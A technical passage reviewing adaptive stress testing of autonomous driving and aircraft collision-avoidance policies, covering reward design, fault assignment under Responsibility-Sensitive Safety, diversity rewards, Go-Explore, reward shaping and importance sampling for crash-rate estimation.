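with $\mu_i$ the expected value of component $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. Koren and colleagues set every expected value to zero, so the expected pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction and the expected sensor makes no errors. They chose a variance of 0.01 for sideways acceleration and 0.1 for everything else, which gives standard deviations of 0.1 and about 0.32. A sideways acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared, with no other deviation, has an $M$ of 3 and costs $\log 4\approx1.39$ points. The same acceleration in the walking direction has an $M$ of 0.95 and costs 0.67.

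An episode that ends with the pedestrian 5 metres from the car loses 15,000 points. The penalties for improbable steps could never add up to that much in practice, because losing even 10,000 points over 100 steps would require an $M$ of about $10^{43}$ at every step. Any collision therefore scores better than any near miss, and the step penalties only determine which collision scores best.

The term $\log(1+M)$ is only a rough substitute for a log-probability. Koren and colleagues modelled the actions with a normal distribution, whose log-density falls by $M^2/2$ as an action moves away from the average. The difference affects which path scores highest, for example when a pedestrian could gain the same sideways speed either in one step at 0.6 metres per second squared or in six steps at 0.1 metres per second squared.

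| Penalty per step | One step with $M=6$ | Six steps with $M=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $M^2/2$ (normal distribution) | 18 | 3 |
| $\log(1+M)$ (crosswalk test) | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| $M$ (later version) | 6 | 6 |

Under the normal distribution, the gradual turn is about three million times more likely than the sudden one, but the crosswalk reward gives the sudden turn the better score. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used $M$ itself, which gives the two turns equal scores. The collision with the best reward in these experiments may therefore not be the most probable one, even if the pedestrian model is correct.

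### Tree search against a neural network

Koren and colleagues compared two solvers. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the choices it has tried and runs random simulations from the ends of the branches. It mostly explores branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited. As in the aircraft tests, it chose random seeds. The deep reinforcement learning solver was a neural network trained with TRPO. It received the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car and produced an average action. The simulator then sampled the actual action at random around that average. A reward closer to zero means a smaller total penalty.

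| Scenario | Tree search: simulator calls | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Neural network: simulator calls | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.91\times10^8$ | −131 | −71 | $8\times10^5$ | −62 |
| 2 | $1.85\times10^6$ | −38 | −15 | $8\times10^5$ | −1.7 |
| 3 | $1.61\times10^9$ | −161 | −104 | $1\times10^6$ | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1% of the simulator calls that tree search does. That is true in scenario 1 (0.16%) and scenario 3 (0.06%), but not in scenario 2 (43%).

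The table also overstates the network's advantage because its two columns of calls measure different things. For tree search, Koren and colleagues took the average number of calls before a run first simulated a collision and multiplied it by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the results. For the network, they counted the calls until training settled on a solution. Without the multiplier, tree search took about 18,500 calls to find a collision in scenario 2, compared with the network's 800,000. In scenarios 1 and 3, which were harder, it still needed about 6 and 16 times as many calls as the network.

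The network found a better-scoring path than tree search every time. Much of the gap came from sensor noise. In tree search, one seed sets all the random values of a step together, so the search could not easily choose a useful movement while keeping the sensor errors at zero. With the noise removed, tree search's path in scenario 1 scored −71, close to the network's −62.

### Who was to blame

In scenario 1, both solvers turned the pedestrian towards the car. Under tree search, the pedestrian almost stopped in the road and then turned hard left into the vehicle, while the network's path was smoother. In scenario 2, the pedestrian did little more than keep walking. In scenario 3, the car hit the second pedestrian, who had moved much like the one in scenario 1.

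Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in scenarios 1 and 3, and say that developers can learn nothing from these collisions about how to improve the car. They blame the car in scenario 2, because it did not check for people approaching the crosswalk and then had very little time to react. They suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb.

The reward did not distinguish these cases because $E$ contained every collision, and each one earned the same final reward of zero. The difference between −62 and −1.7 reflects how unusually the pedestrian moved, whoever was at fault. Koren and colleagues proposed limiting $E$ to collisions for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal rule for assigning blame, and later versions of AST added one to the reward.

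Likelihood gives some indirect information about fault, because a car that hits a pedestrian who is crossing normally is probably to blame. A single search over all three starting positions would have scored best with the scenario 2 collision. But Koren and colleagues searched each scenario separately, and the best-scoring collisions in scenarios 1 and 3 still involved a pedestrian walking into the car's path.

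This problem gets worse as the tested policy improves. If developers extend the car's sensing and the car now stops for the pedestrian in scenario 2, they will be searching for a less likely collision when they start again from the same position. The search can still return a collision as long as one is possible, even if the pedestrian must behave absurdly to cause it. Developers then need a separate rule for deciding when a collision is too unlikely to matter.

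### Searching many starting positions

Koren and Kochenderfer tried a single search over a continuous range of starting positions and speeds for the same car and pedestrian. They divided the range into 32 regions, and their network, trained on the whole range, found a collision in every region. When run separately from the centre of each region, the older network found collisions in 29 regions and tree search in 21. The highest-scoring collision did not start from any of the 32 centres, so a tester who checked only those points would have missed it.

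That collision had a total penalty of 91.67, which is surprisingly high because the range included the pedestrian's starting position and speed from scenario 2, where the earlier network had found a path with a penalty of 1.7. Converting from $\log(1+M)$ to $M$ raises that penalty to 4.5 at most. Koren and Kochenderfer state that they kept the earlier simulation, pedestrian model and driving model. Unless the two tests differed in some other way, their search missed a much more likely collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* warns that AST can converge on a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

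### What likelihood is worth to a tester

The main argument for seeking likely failures is that, if two failures are equally harmful, repairing the more common one prevents more accidents. Repairs can also have drawbacks. According to Lee and colleagues, the designers of ACAS X could have made it intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then have issued more alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often pilots make such manoeuvres. Koren and colleagues add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure.

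These arguments depend on an accurate model of behaviour. In the crosswalk model, a pedestrian is most likely to keep walking at the same speed whether or not a car is coming, though Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention. Many people would stop for a car approaching at 11 metres per second, so the collision in scenario 2 is probably less likely than its score implies. The aircraft tests had a similar weakness. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before instructing them to climb or descend, but the simulator left out the effect of these alerts, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than the model predicted.

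Small changes to the probability model can greatly change the estimated likelihoods. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a sideways acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared is 1.1% as likely as none at all. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 32% as likely. Over five such steps, the difference grows to a factor of about 21 million. AST also treats the steps as independent, while a real pedestrian who has started to drift sideways will often continue, so one lapse of attention is counted as several separate unlikely events.

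Even with a perfect model, the most likely path may not belong to the most common failure type. Suppose one failure type can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million. Another can happen in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in ten million. AST returns the first, although the second type is 100 times more common in total. The upper limit applies to single paths, so it is a poor guide to the overall risk. Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure as separate tasks.

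Like other searches for single failures, AST tends to converge on one path. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) also points out this drawback. In the aircraft tests, the variety among near-collisions came from the 100 starting situations, and Lee and colleagues grouped the near-collisions by hand.

They also developed differential AST, which excludes some of the failures that no system could have avoided. It runs the tested system and an older one side by side, rewarding the solver when the tested system fails and penalising it when the older one does. A search from 2,700 starting situations found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. With the roles reversed, it found 39. These results are evidence, but not proof, that a different system could have prevented the near-collision. Once the two systems give different instructions,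 the same seed can produce different pilot manoeuvres, so the older system may have faced an easier encounter.

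## Changing the stress-testing reward: fault, variety and distance

Adaptive stress testing often returns collisions that the car could not avoid, and it tends to return the same kind repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward in two ways, one for each problem. Another change, from 2020, removed the shaping reward for distance.

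### Counting only collisions in which the car broke a rule

To decide fault, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Its rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. If a car drives at speed $v_r$ behind something that moves at speed $v_f$ in the same direction, the safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12\,a\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

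The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The car accelerates at rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$, while the road user ahead brakes at $b_{\max}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the road user ahead covers. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and what each road user must do depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the distance along the road, the car behind must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time. If it was the sideways distance, each must stop moving sideways towards the other, so a car already driving straight doesn't have to do anything more.

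Corso and colleagues applied these rules at every time step and classified the car's behaviour as proper or improper. Let $f_{\text{imp}}$ be the share of improper steps in an episode. A collision counts as a failure only if

$$f_{\text{imp}}>f_{\text{crit}},$$

where the tester sets the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$ at zero or above, but below 1. A collision in which the car kept to the rules no longer earns the reward for a failure.

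For the crosswalk test with one pedestrian, they trained one neural network with the original reward and one with the RSS reward, drew 1,000 action sequences from each, and kept those that ended in a collision. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every episode that ended in a collision, and for more than a quarter of the episode in most of them.

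In a typical collision from the original search, the car slowed as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. In a typical collision from the RSS search, the pedestrian walked out in front of the car, and errors in the car's sensor readings kept it from stopping.

The second case is less clear because the adversary chose the sensor errors. RSS uses the pedestrian's true position, so a policy that reacts sensibly to false measurements still counts as behaving improperly. If real sensors make such errors, the developer has found a weakness, though it may be in the sensing rather than the driving policy.

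### Half a second of response time

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. They set both braking rates to $0.7g$ and the acceleration to $0.1g$, with $g=9.8$ metres per second squared. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 11.17 metres per second, the safe distance is then

$$\frac{11.17^2}{2\times0.7\times9.8}\approx9.1\text{ metres}.$$

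With a response time of half a second, it becomes

$$5.59+0.12+9.91\approx15.6\text{ metres}.$$

The choice can reverse the verdict on a collision. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the car's path and starts walking into it at 1.4 metres per second when the car is 12 metres away. The car brakes at $0.7g$ half a second later and hits the pedestrian at about 6 metres per second.

With a response time of zero, the distance along the road is still safe when the pedestrian starts to move. A quarter of a second later, the distance falls below 9.1 metres and the car has to brake. The car is at fault because it brakes a quarter of a second after that. If it had braked on time, it would have stopped just short of the pedestrian.

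With a response time of half a second, 12 metres was already too short when the pedestrian moved, so the sideways distance became unsafe last. The car was driving straight and did everything these rules require, and under them it would have been blameless even if it had never braked.

A longer response time can also put the car at fault by increasing the distance it must keep. If two cars drive at the same speed and can brake equally hard, a response time of zero makes the safe distance zero, so one car may follow a metre behind the other. At 11.17 metres per second, a response time of half a second requires a gap of 6.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. Corso and colleagues say testers should choose them carefully, since they affect which failures the search returns.

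### Improper steps and causes

A car can break a rule without causing the collision that follows. Suppose it drives too close to another road user for one second of a five-second episode, restores the safe distance, and then a pedestrian runs into its side. Because 20% of the steps are improper, the collision counts as a failure with a 10% threshold. The original RSS model avoids this mistake by considering only the unbroken stretch of danger immediately before the collision.

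Improper behaviour just before the collision is better evidence that the car caused it, but it is not conclusive either. The other road user may also have broken a rule, for example by braking harder than $b_{\max}$, and a car that responded properly might still have crashed. To establish the cause, a tester would have to replay the episode with a car that follows the rules and see whether it still collides. Some later tests of responsibility make this kind of comparison.

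The share also depends on the episode's length. A half-second lapse is 25% of a two-second episode but 10% of a five-second one, so starting the car further from the crosswalk can bring the share for the same collision below the threshold.

The rule can also miss avoidable collisions, because Corso and colleagues used only the rules on longitudinal and lateral distance and left out the duty to take evasive action. In the example with the longer response time, a car that never brakes is not at fault under those rules, even though prompt braking would have prevented the collision.

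Human judgements can replace some of these formulas. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label simulated highway situations as dangerous or safe, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching situations that the network considered dangerous. They used RSS only to check the results. In one of two starting situations, the median share of improper behaviour was 32%, compared with 21% for a reward based on the distance to the car ahead. However, the labels did not record who caused the danger, and it could have been another driver.

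### Rewarding paths that differ

For the problem of repetition, Corso and colleagues rewarded each new failure for being unlike the failures already found. They divided each path into $n$ consecutive pieces and replaced every piece with its average position, which makes paths of different lengths comparable. If $c_1^i$ and $c_2^i$ are the average positions of piece $i$ on two paths, the dissimilarity of the paths is

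$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert c_1^i-c_2^i\right\rVert .$$

Two paths that run side by side two metres apart have a dissimilarity of 2. A failure then earns

$$\frac{w}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}D(\tau,\tau_i)$$

in place of the usual zero. The tester chooses the weight $w$, and $\mu$ is the number of earlier failures in the comparison.

The experiment had two cars and two pedestrians, who started on opposite sides of the crosswalk. The lead car started 20 metres away at 11.1 metres per second, and the second car followed 17 metres behind it at 12.5 metres per second. A failure occurred when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Corso and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward to find the 25 best failures.

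| Failure type | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures from the original search, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved towards it. With the new reward, the search also found ten failures in which the lead car braked too little or the second car followed too closely. These may point to flaws in the driving policy. The other 15 (60%) were still the kind that the car could not prevent.

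The new reward measures the distance between paths, not whether the failures have different causes. Two paths can differ a great deal even though the failure type is the same, for example if a pedestrian runs into the lead car in both episodes but the car stops three metres from the crosswalk in one and nine metres from it in the other. Two paths may also be almost identical even though one car hit a pedestrian because it misjudged the pedestrian's position and the other because the pedestrian suddenly sped up.

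The measure also does not account for speed. Two cars that drive along the same straight line, one at 5 metres per second and the other at 10, have nearly the same average positions, so their dissimilarity is close to zero. A difference in how fast a car approached a crosswalk could matter more to a developer than a few metres of sideways movement.

The weight $w$ also forces a compromise between likelihood and variety. If it is small, the most likely failure still scores best, and the reward does little to steer the search towards others. With a large weight, an absurd path that is unlike anything found so far can outscore a plausible one. The failure with the best score is then no longer the most likely one, which adaptive stress testing was meant to find.

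Corso and colleagues left combining their two changes to future work. A combined search would discard the 15 collisions that pedestrians caused, if the RSS rules classified them correctly, and would reward variety among the rest. The response time would matter more than it did with one car. If it were set to zero, the second car could follow the lead car at any distance without taking an improper step, as long as their speeds matched. Only steps in the last moments before the failure would count as improper, so the second car's share of improper steps could fall below the threshold.

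More recent work describes failures by features closer to their causes. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, recorded which cars collided, how long the collision took to happen and how often the cars accelerated hard, then measured how evenly the failures covered the possible values. On a single-lane road, a method that repeatedly samples around its best attempts found about 528 failures per 1,000 samples, while an adversary trained with reinforcement learning found about 104, though the adversary's failures were spread slightly more evenly. On a multi-lane road, the adversary found more failures, 155 against 118, and they were more varied by one measure of spread but less varied by the other.

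### Searching without a distance reward

The usual reward for an episode without a collision is $-\alpha-\beta d$, where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) set $\beta$ to zero. They argued that for many systems a tester may not know how to measure closeness to failure.

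Without the distance term, every episode that ends without a collision gets the same large penalty, so only the penalty for improbable steps distinguishes these episodes. If a good driving policy fails only after unlikely events, an adversary that learns from this penalty to avoid unlikely actions also learns to avoid failures.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) developed the Go-Explore algorithm for problems of this kind in video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. An ordinary learner that has reached a promising place makes small random changes to its behaviour as it tries to go back there. The longer and more exact the route, the more likely one of those changes is to prevent it from getting there.

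Go-Explore therefore separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, called cells, together with the actions that led to each. In every round it picks a cell, repeats the recorded actions, and then acts at random. Whenever it reaches a new cell, or an old one with a better score, it updates the archive. In the video games, a cell was the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels, so that nearly identical screens counted as one place. On Montezuma's Revenge the algorithm averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge, almost four times the previous best.

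Koren and Kochenderfer defined each cell by the time step and a rounded version of the adversary's latest action. They could not use the simulation's state because they wanted to treat the simulator as a black box. For example, two episodes reach the same cell if the pedestrian accelerates in roughly the same way at step 20. Replaying the recorded actions restores the situation, as replaying the seeds did in the aircraft tests.

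The search favours cells that have a high estimated value and cells that it has rarely used. With the experiment's settings, it would pick a cell that has never had a turn about four times as often as an equally valued cell with 100 turns and 100 visits. After a single turn, the advantage shrinks to about a third.

Under this definition, a pedestrian in the middle of the road at step 20 and one still on the kerb share a cell if their latest actions match, although only one of them may be close to a collision. The archive keeps the path with the better score, which may be the more ordinary one if no collision has occurred yet.

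### Learning from the end backwards

Random exploration can find a collision, but the path to it usually contains unnecessary and unlikely movements. Koren and Kochenderfer improved the path with the backwards algorithm, which trains a neural network from one example. Training begins near the end of the example, where only the last few actions have to be right. The starting point then moves back one step at a time, so the network has already been trained on the steps that follow. Because the network still varies its actions, it can find a more likely path than the example.

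The original algorithm trains the network from each starting point until it does at least as well as the example. Koren and Kochenderfer instead trained for a small fixed number of rounds at each point, to keep the total amount of computation predictable.

They compared deep reinforcement learning, tree search and Go-Explore in three versions of the crosswalk test.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
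| Distance reward | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's start, from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length of episode | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Collision | None | None |
| Tree search | Collision | Collision | None |
| Go-Explore | Collision | Collision | Collision |

Only Go-Explore found a collision in every version, but its collisions were not the most likely ones. In the easy version, its best collision scored worst of the three methods, and deep reinforcement learning alone did better even after the backwards algorithm had improved Go-Explore's collision. In the medium version, tree search found more likely collisions than Go-Explore before and after that improvement. The backwards algorithm improved every collision the methods found.

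The medium version removes the distance reward and starts the pedestrian two metres further away than the easy version does. A collision then requires some unlikely action, whereas in the easy version a pedestrian who behaves exactly as expected gets hit. Either change may explain why deep reinforcement learning failed, and only a run with the distance reward and the more distant pedestrian could show which change was responsible.

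Going from medium to hard is a cleaner comparison because only the length of the time step changes. Shorter steps double the number of decisions and make random behaviour less effective, because more of the random accelerations cancel out. If the accelerations are independent and have the same range, the typical change in the pedestrian's speed over an episode is about 30% smaller.

The failures of the other two methods also depend on the budget. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulation steps, as it does in later experiments with the backwards algorithm, each solver had about 50,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes in the medium version and 500 in the hard one. In the first crosswalk test, the network used 800,000 simulator calls before its training settled. The experiment is evidence that Go-Explore finds collisions sooner without a distance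 reward, but the other methods might have found them later.

The later experiments used the backwards algorithm to carry failures from a low-fidelity simulator to a high-fidelity one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a version of the crosswalk test with half-second steps, then used the collision as an example for a version with tenth-of-a-second steps. The network took 19,760 high-fidelity steps to find a collision, or 15,230 if it had already trained in the low-fidelity simulator, compared with 44,800 for a search that began in the high-fidelity simulator. Since the low-fidelity search also took 25,600 steps, the saving is large only if those steps take much less computation.

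### Three effects of a shaping reward

A shaping reward can change which behaviour is optimal. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

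The same thing can happen to an adversary. Suppose a collision earns 100 points and ends the episode, and the tester adds 10 points for every step a pedestrian spends within two metres of the car. A pedestrian who walks beside a slow car for 50 steps earns 500 points, so the best adversary under this reward avoids the collision.

Some changes to the reward are intended to make a different failure score best. Corso and colleagues did this when they counted only collisions that involved improper driving, and again when they rewarded dissimilar paths.

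A shaping reward can also leave the optimum unchanged and affect only what the search finds within its budget. Training covers a fraction of the possible behaviours. It follows the differences in reward it encounters from its starting point, and stops when the tester runs out of time. The shaping reward can therefore determine whether training finds any failure by then and, if there are several, which one it finds.

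Finally, some shaping rewards provably leave the optimum unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for rewards of the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The method is called potential-based shaping. If the potential is minus the distance to the car and $\gamma$ is 1, a pedestrian who moves from ten metres away to seven earns 3 points and loses them again by moving back. Going back and forth earns nothing.

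The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a whole episode, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The adversary cannot influence the starting state $s_0$. If every final state has zero potential, the whole sum equals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every behaviour, so the ranking of behaviours does not change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that, when episodes end, the guarantee depends on final states having zero potential. In the example, a pedestrian who starts ten metres away earns 10 points in total wherever the episode ends, because the last step adds one point for each remaining metre.

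Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward of another form can change the optimum in some problem. A tester would need to know more about the particular problem to rule this out.

### Why the distance term leaves the best collision in place

The distance term of adaptive stress testing does not meet the condition on final states, because it adds $-\beta d$ at the end of the episode and no final step cancels it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee. However, the tester also knows how large the rewards are in this problem.

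Let $C$ be the total penalty for improbable steps in an episode. The return is

$$G=\begin{cases}-C & \text{with a collision}\\ -\alpha-\beta d-C & \text{without one.}\end{cases}$$

Neither $\beta$ nor $d$ appears in the first line, so the distance term cannot change the order of the collisions. An episode without a collision never scores above $-\alpha$. As long as $C$ stays below $\alpha$ for every collision, every collision scores higher than every episode without one, and the distance term can only reorder the episodes without a collision. The best behaviour is then the collision with the smallest penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$.

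The condition also holds comfortably when the penalty is the Mahalanobis distance itself, as in the later crosswalk tests. Corso and colleagues limited accelerations and sensor errors to 1 and set $\alpha$ to 10,000. With the standard deviations of the first crosswalk test, the Mahalanobis distance of a single step is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.01}+5\times\frac{1}{0.1}}\approx12.2,$$

and 50 such steps cost about 612 points. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) recommends very large values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the same purpose, so that the search finds a failure first and makes it more likely afterwards.

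Other rewards can violate the condition. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes a simpler alternative that minimises $c-\lambda p$, where $c$ measures how far the path was from a failure, $p$ is the probability of the path and $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose $c$ is the distance in metres, with zero for a collision, and $\lambda$ is 100. A near miss at half a metre with a probability of 1% scores $-0.5$, while a collision with a probability of one in a million scores $-0.0001$, so the near miss is preferred because its score is lower. The overview notes that this version may be easier to optimise, but its best result may not be a failure.

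The argument also assumes that the adversary controls everything random in the simulator, as adaptive stress testing requires. If some randomness is outside its control, the same behaviour may cause a collision in only some episodes, and training compares average rewards. Suppose one behaviour causes a collision in 90% of episodes and otherwise ends five metres from the car, while another succeeds in 89% and otherwise ends half a metre away. With $\alpha$ at 10,000 and $\beta$ at 1,000, and ignoring the penalties for improbable steps, the averages are $-1{,}500$ and $-1{,}155$, so the less successful behaviour scores better. Without the distance term, the averages are $-1{,}000$ and $-1{,}100$, and the more successful behaviour scores better. In this case the distance term changes the optimum, which potential-based shaping would not do.

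When Corso and colleagues introduced the RSS reward, they replaced $\beta d$ with $\beta f_{\text{imp}}$ to guide the search towards episodes with more improper driving. In their printed formula, however, the term is negative, so more improper driving lowers an episode's score. A positive sign would fit their explanation. A wrong sign would have made the search harder, but it would not have changed which failure scored best, because the term applies only to episodes without a failure that counts.

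The search can favor some types of failure even when the optimum is unchanged. In the experiment with two cars, a collision between the cars also counted as a failure, but the distance term measured only how close a car came to a pedestrian. It therefore rewarded near misses with pedestrians but not near misses between the cars. This may partly explain why all 25 failures in the original list involved pedestrians, though the search for dissimilar paths kept the same term and still found six collisions between the cars.

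Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, when a problem is small enough to store a separate value for every state, this shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's initial value estimates. Those estimates stop mattering with unlimited training, but with a few thousand episodes they can determine which failures the tester finds.

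## Estimating how often a policy crashes

Developers cannot tell from a list of collisions, however varied, how often the tested policy would crash in ordinary traffic. An adversary that causes a crash in 95% of episodes may be using maneuvers that real drivers make every day or almost never. Some researchers therefore use learned adversaries to measure a crash rate. These adversaries are still trained to create danger, so the researchers apply a statistical correction to avoid overestimating the rate.

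### Importance sampling

The correction is called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a test run $x$ in normal traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability under the sampler, the process that generates the test runs. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After $n$ runs, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i).$$

This fraction is the run's weight. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in 1 of every 1,000 normal runs, and the tested policy crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. If the sampler puts a sharp cut-in into half of all runs, each of those runs has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. A test of 1,000 runs then contains about 50 crashes, and the estimate is $50\times0.002/1{,}000=0.0001$, which matches the true rate. Normal driving would produce an average of one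 crash in 10,000 runs.

The estimate is correct on average if the sampler gives a positive probability to every crash that can occur in normal traffic. Among such samplers, the choice affects only how widely the estimates scatter. The ideal sampler would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so one run would be enough. Building this sampler would require already knowing the crash rate, but the ideal shows how a good sampler differs from an adversary rewarded for collisions. The adversary can repeat one crash without losing reward, whereas a good sampler has to produce every type of failure.

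The weights also add up all the slightly different ways a type of failure can happen, unlike a search for the single most likely failure.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues also used their racing-simulator failure predictor for importance sampling. The tester controls only the shape of the track, which is described by 12 numbers. The predictor is a small neural network that estimates the risk of failure from the track shape and how far the agent's training has progressed. They trained it on the last 150,000 episodes of the agent's training. To test the finished agent, they used its predictions for the final stage of training.

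This works if the earlier versions failed on the same kinds of track as the finished agent. An early version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many examples of difficult tracks. The predictor may still misjudge how often the finished agent fails overall, but this matters little because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the sampler.

To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew one random track at a time and ran the agent on it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk. A track with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of being run, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% had a 1% chance. They proved that using the square root gives the estimate the lowest variance when the outcome also depends on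 chance events outside the tester's control.

With this sampler, 750 episodes were enough to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 episodes on random tracks. This roughly fifteenfold reduction is much smaller than the roughly 200-fold reduction for finding a first failure, because a search can stop after finding one kind of difficult track, while an estimate has to cover every kind.

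The method cut the average time to find a failure from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes. Including the roughly five minutes needed to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster. The agent's developers already had training data from earlier versions of the agent, so they did not need to collect more, but an outside tester may not have access to those versions.

Uesato and colleagues infer from the small scatter in their estimates that their sampler covered all the failures, since a failure it produced too rarely would get a huge weight and distort the estimate. That reasoning holds only if the sampler occasionally produces the neglected failure. The five million random episodes they ran to measure the true rate are better evidence, but few testers could run enough episodes to check a safer policy this way. They acknowledge that a predictor that underestimates the risk of failure on some tracks will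 often make the estimate too low. They suggest running a random test in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Dangerous moments in ordinary traffic

Traffic is harder to sample than a track, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its manoeuvres. If a sampler alters 100 manoeuvres and each weight is typically off by 10%, the product typically varies by a factor of about 2.7. With 1,000 altered manoeuvres, the factor is about 24, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

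In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this by altering only one car at a time, and only at dangerous moments. They used recordings of highway driving in Michigan to calculate how often people choose each of 33 manoeuvres in a given situation. The manoeuvres are a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and 31 accelerations. In ordinary simulated traffic, the simulator uses these probabilities to draw a manoeuvre for every surrounding car once a second.

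For the adversarial version, they calculate the criticality of each manoeuvre $u$ that a nearby car could make in situation $s$:

$$V(u\mid s)=P(u\mid s)\times P(\text{crash}\mid s,u).$$

If any car's manoeuvres have a total criticality above a threshold, the car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second. It draws its manoeuvre from

$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon\,P(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u\mid s)}{\sum_{u'}V(u'\mid s)},$$

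while all other cars drive normally. The following made-up example uses $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Manoeuvre | Normal probability | Chance of a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 98% | 0 | 49% | 2 |
| Brake hard | 1.9% | 1% | 14.7% | 0.13 |
| Cut in | 0.1% | 50% | 36.3% | 0.0028 |

The adversary cuts in about 360 times as often as a normal driver, so a crash that follows counts about 1/360 as much. The adversary never makes a manoeuvre that is absent from the recordings for that situation, because that manoeuvre's probability in normal driving is zero, which makes its criticality zero too. In the experiments, the method altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

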